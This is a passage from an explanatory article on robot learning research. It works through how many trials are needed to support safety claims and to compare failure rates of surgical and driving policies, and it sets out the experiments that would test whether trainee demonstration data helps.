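A helpful human can also hide a robot's errors, just as a driving instructor can hide a learner's. In a live trial with a surgeon, Wang and colleagues' best policy completed 23 of 25 stitches. The surgeon was free to move the thread a few millimeters towards the gripper, as surgeons do for human assistants. The policy still failed on the last stitch in two of the five rounds.

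### How many trials a safety claim needs

SRT-H succeeded on all eight of its test gallbladders, which sounds like strong evidence of safety. But if the true failure rate is p, the chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − p)⁸. This stays above 5% until p reaches

1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

so eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a robot would need 299 trials without a failure. For 0.1%, it would need almost 3,000.

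Comparing two policies takes even more trials. Suppose one fails at a rate of p₁ and the other at p₂. The number of trials each policy needs is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 55 |
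| 10% and 5% | 432 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 |
| 0.4% and 0.2% | 11,700 |

At current success rates, a few dozen trials could reveal a large benefit from trainee data. As robots improve, the same relative benefit becomes much harder to detect. Distinguishing a 4% failure rate from a 2% failure rate would take about 2,280 trials in total, while the whole ImitateCholec dataset used 34 pig tissues.

Researchers can reduce the number of trials needed by starting both policies from the same scenes, as Nelson and colleagues did for three of their four models. If the better policy failed only in scenes where the other also failed, about 400 matched pairs would be enough to tell a 4% failure rate from a 2% one. If the two policies' failures were unrelated, matching would barely reduce the number of trials.

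Simulated trials are cheaper, but their failure rates may not carry over to real robots. The chosen appendectomy policy had trocar violations in 19% of simulated runs but none in 15 sessions on a rabbit cadaver. A simulator may still rank policies correctly, which is enough for a first comparison if researchers check the ranking on a real robot.

### The comparison that would settle the question

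"Does trainee data help?" combines several questions, and each needs its own comparison. The numbers of demonstrations below are only examples.

| Question | Training sets to compare |
|---|---|
| Is a trainee's demonstration worth as much as an expert's? | 200 expert or 200 trainee |
| Is adding trainees better than adding nobody? | 200 expert, with or without 200 trainee |
| Is adding trainees better than adding more experts? | 200 expert and 200 trainee, or 400 expert |
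| Does marking mistakes and corrections help? | 200 expert and 200 trainee, with or without the marks |

Each group should include many people, and the researchers should repeat the training with different members so that one unusual operator can't determine the result. Everyone should use the same equipment and perform the same tasks, unlike in SurgSync. The researchers should also try more than one learning method, because the nut-and-rod results reversed when the policy had no memory.

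The tests should be closed-loop, and some should start after a mistake, such as the needle slipping or the car drifting out of its lane. Raters who don't know which policy they are watching should count torn tissue, cuts to the wrong structure and collisions separately from unfinished tasks. They should also record progress, because a policy that keeps the robot or car still could otherwise appear safe.

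Driving researchers could begin with L2D's matched learner and instructor drives, although they would have to label the learners' mistakes and build a simulator for the tests. Surgical researchers could begin with Open-H-Embodiment's simulated gallbladder recordings, which are already divided into expert and non-expert groups. If the policies could run in the same simulator, each could complete 1,140 trials without using any tissue.
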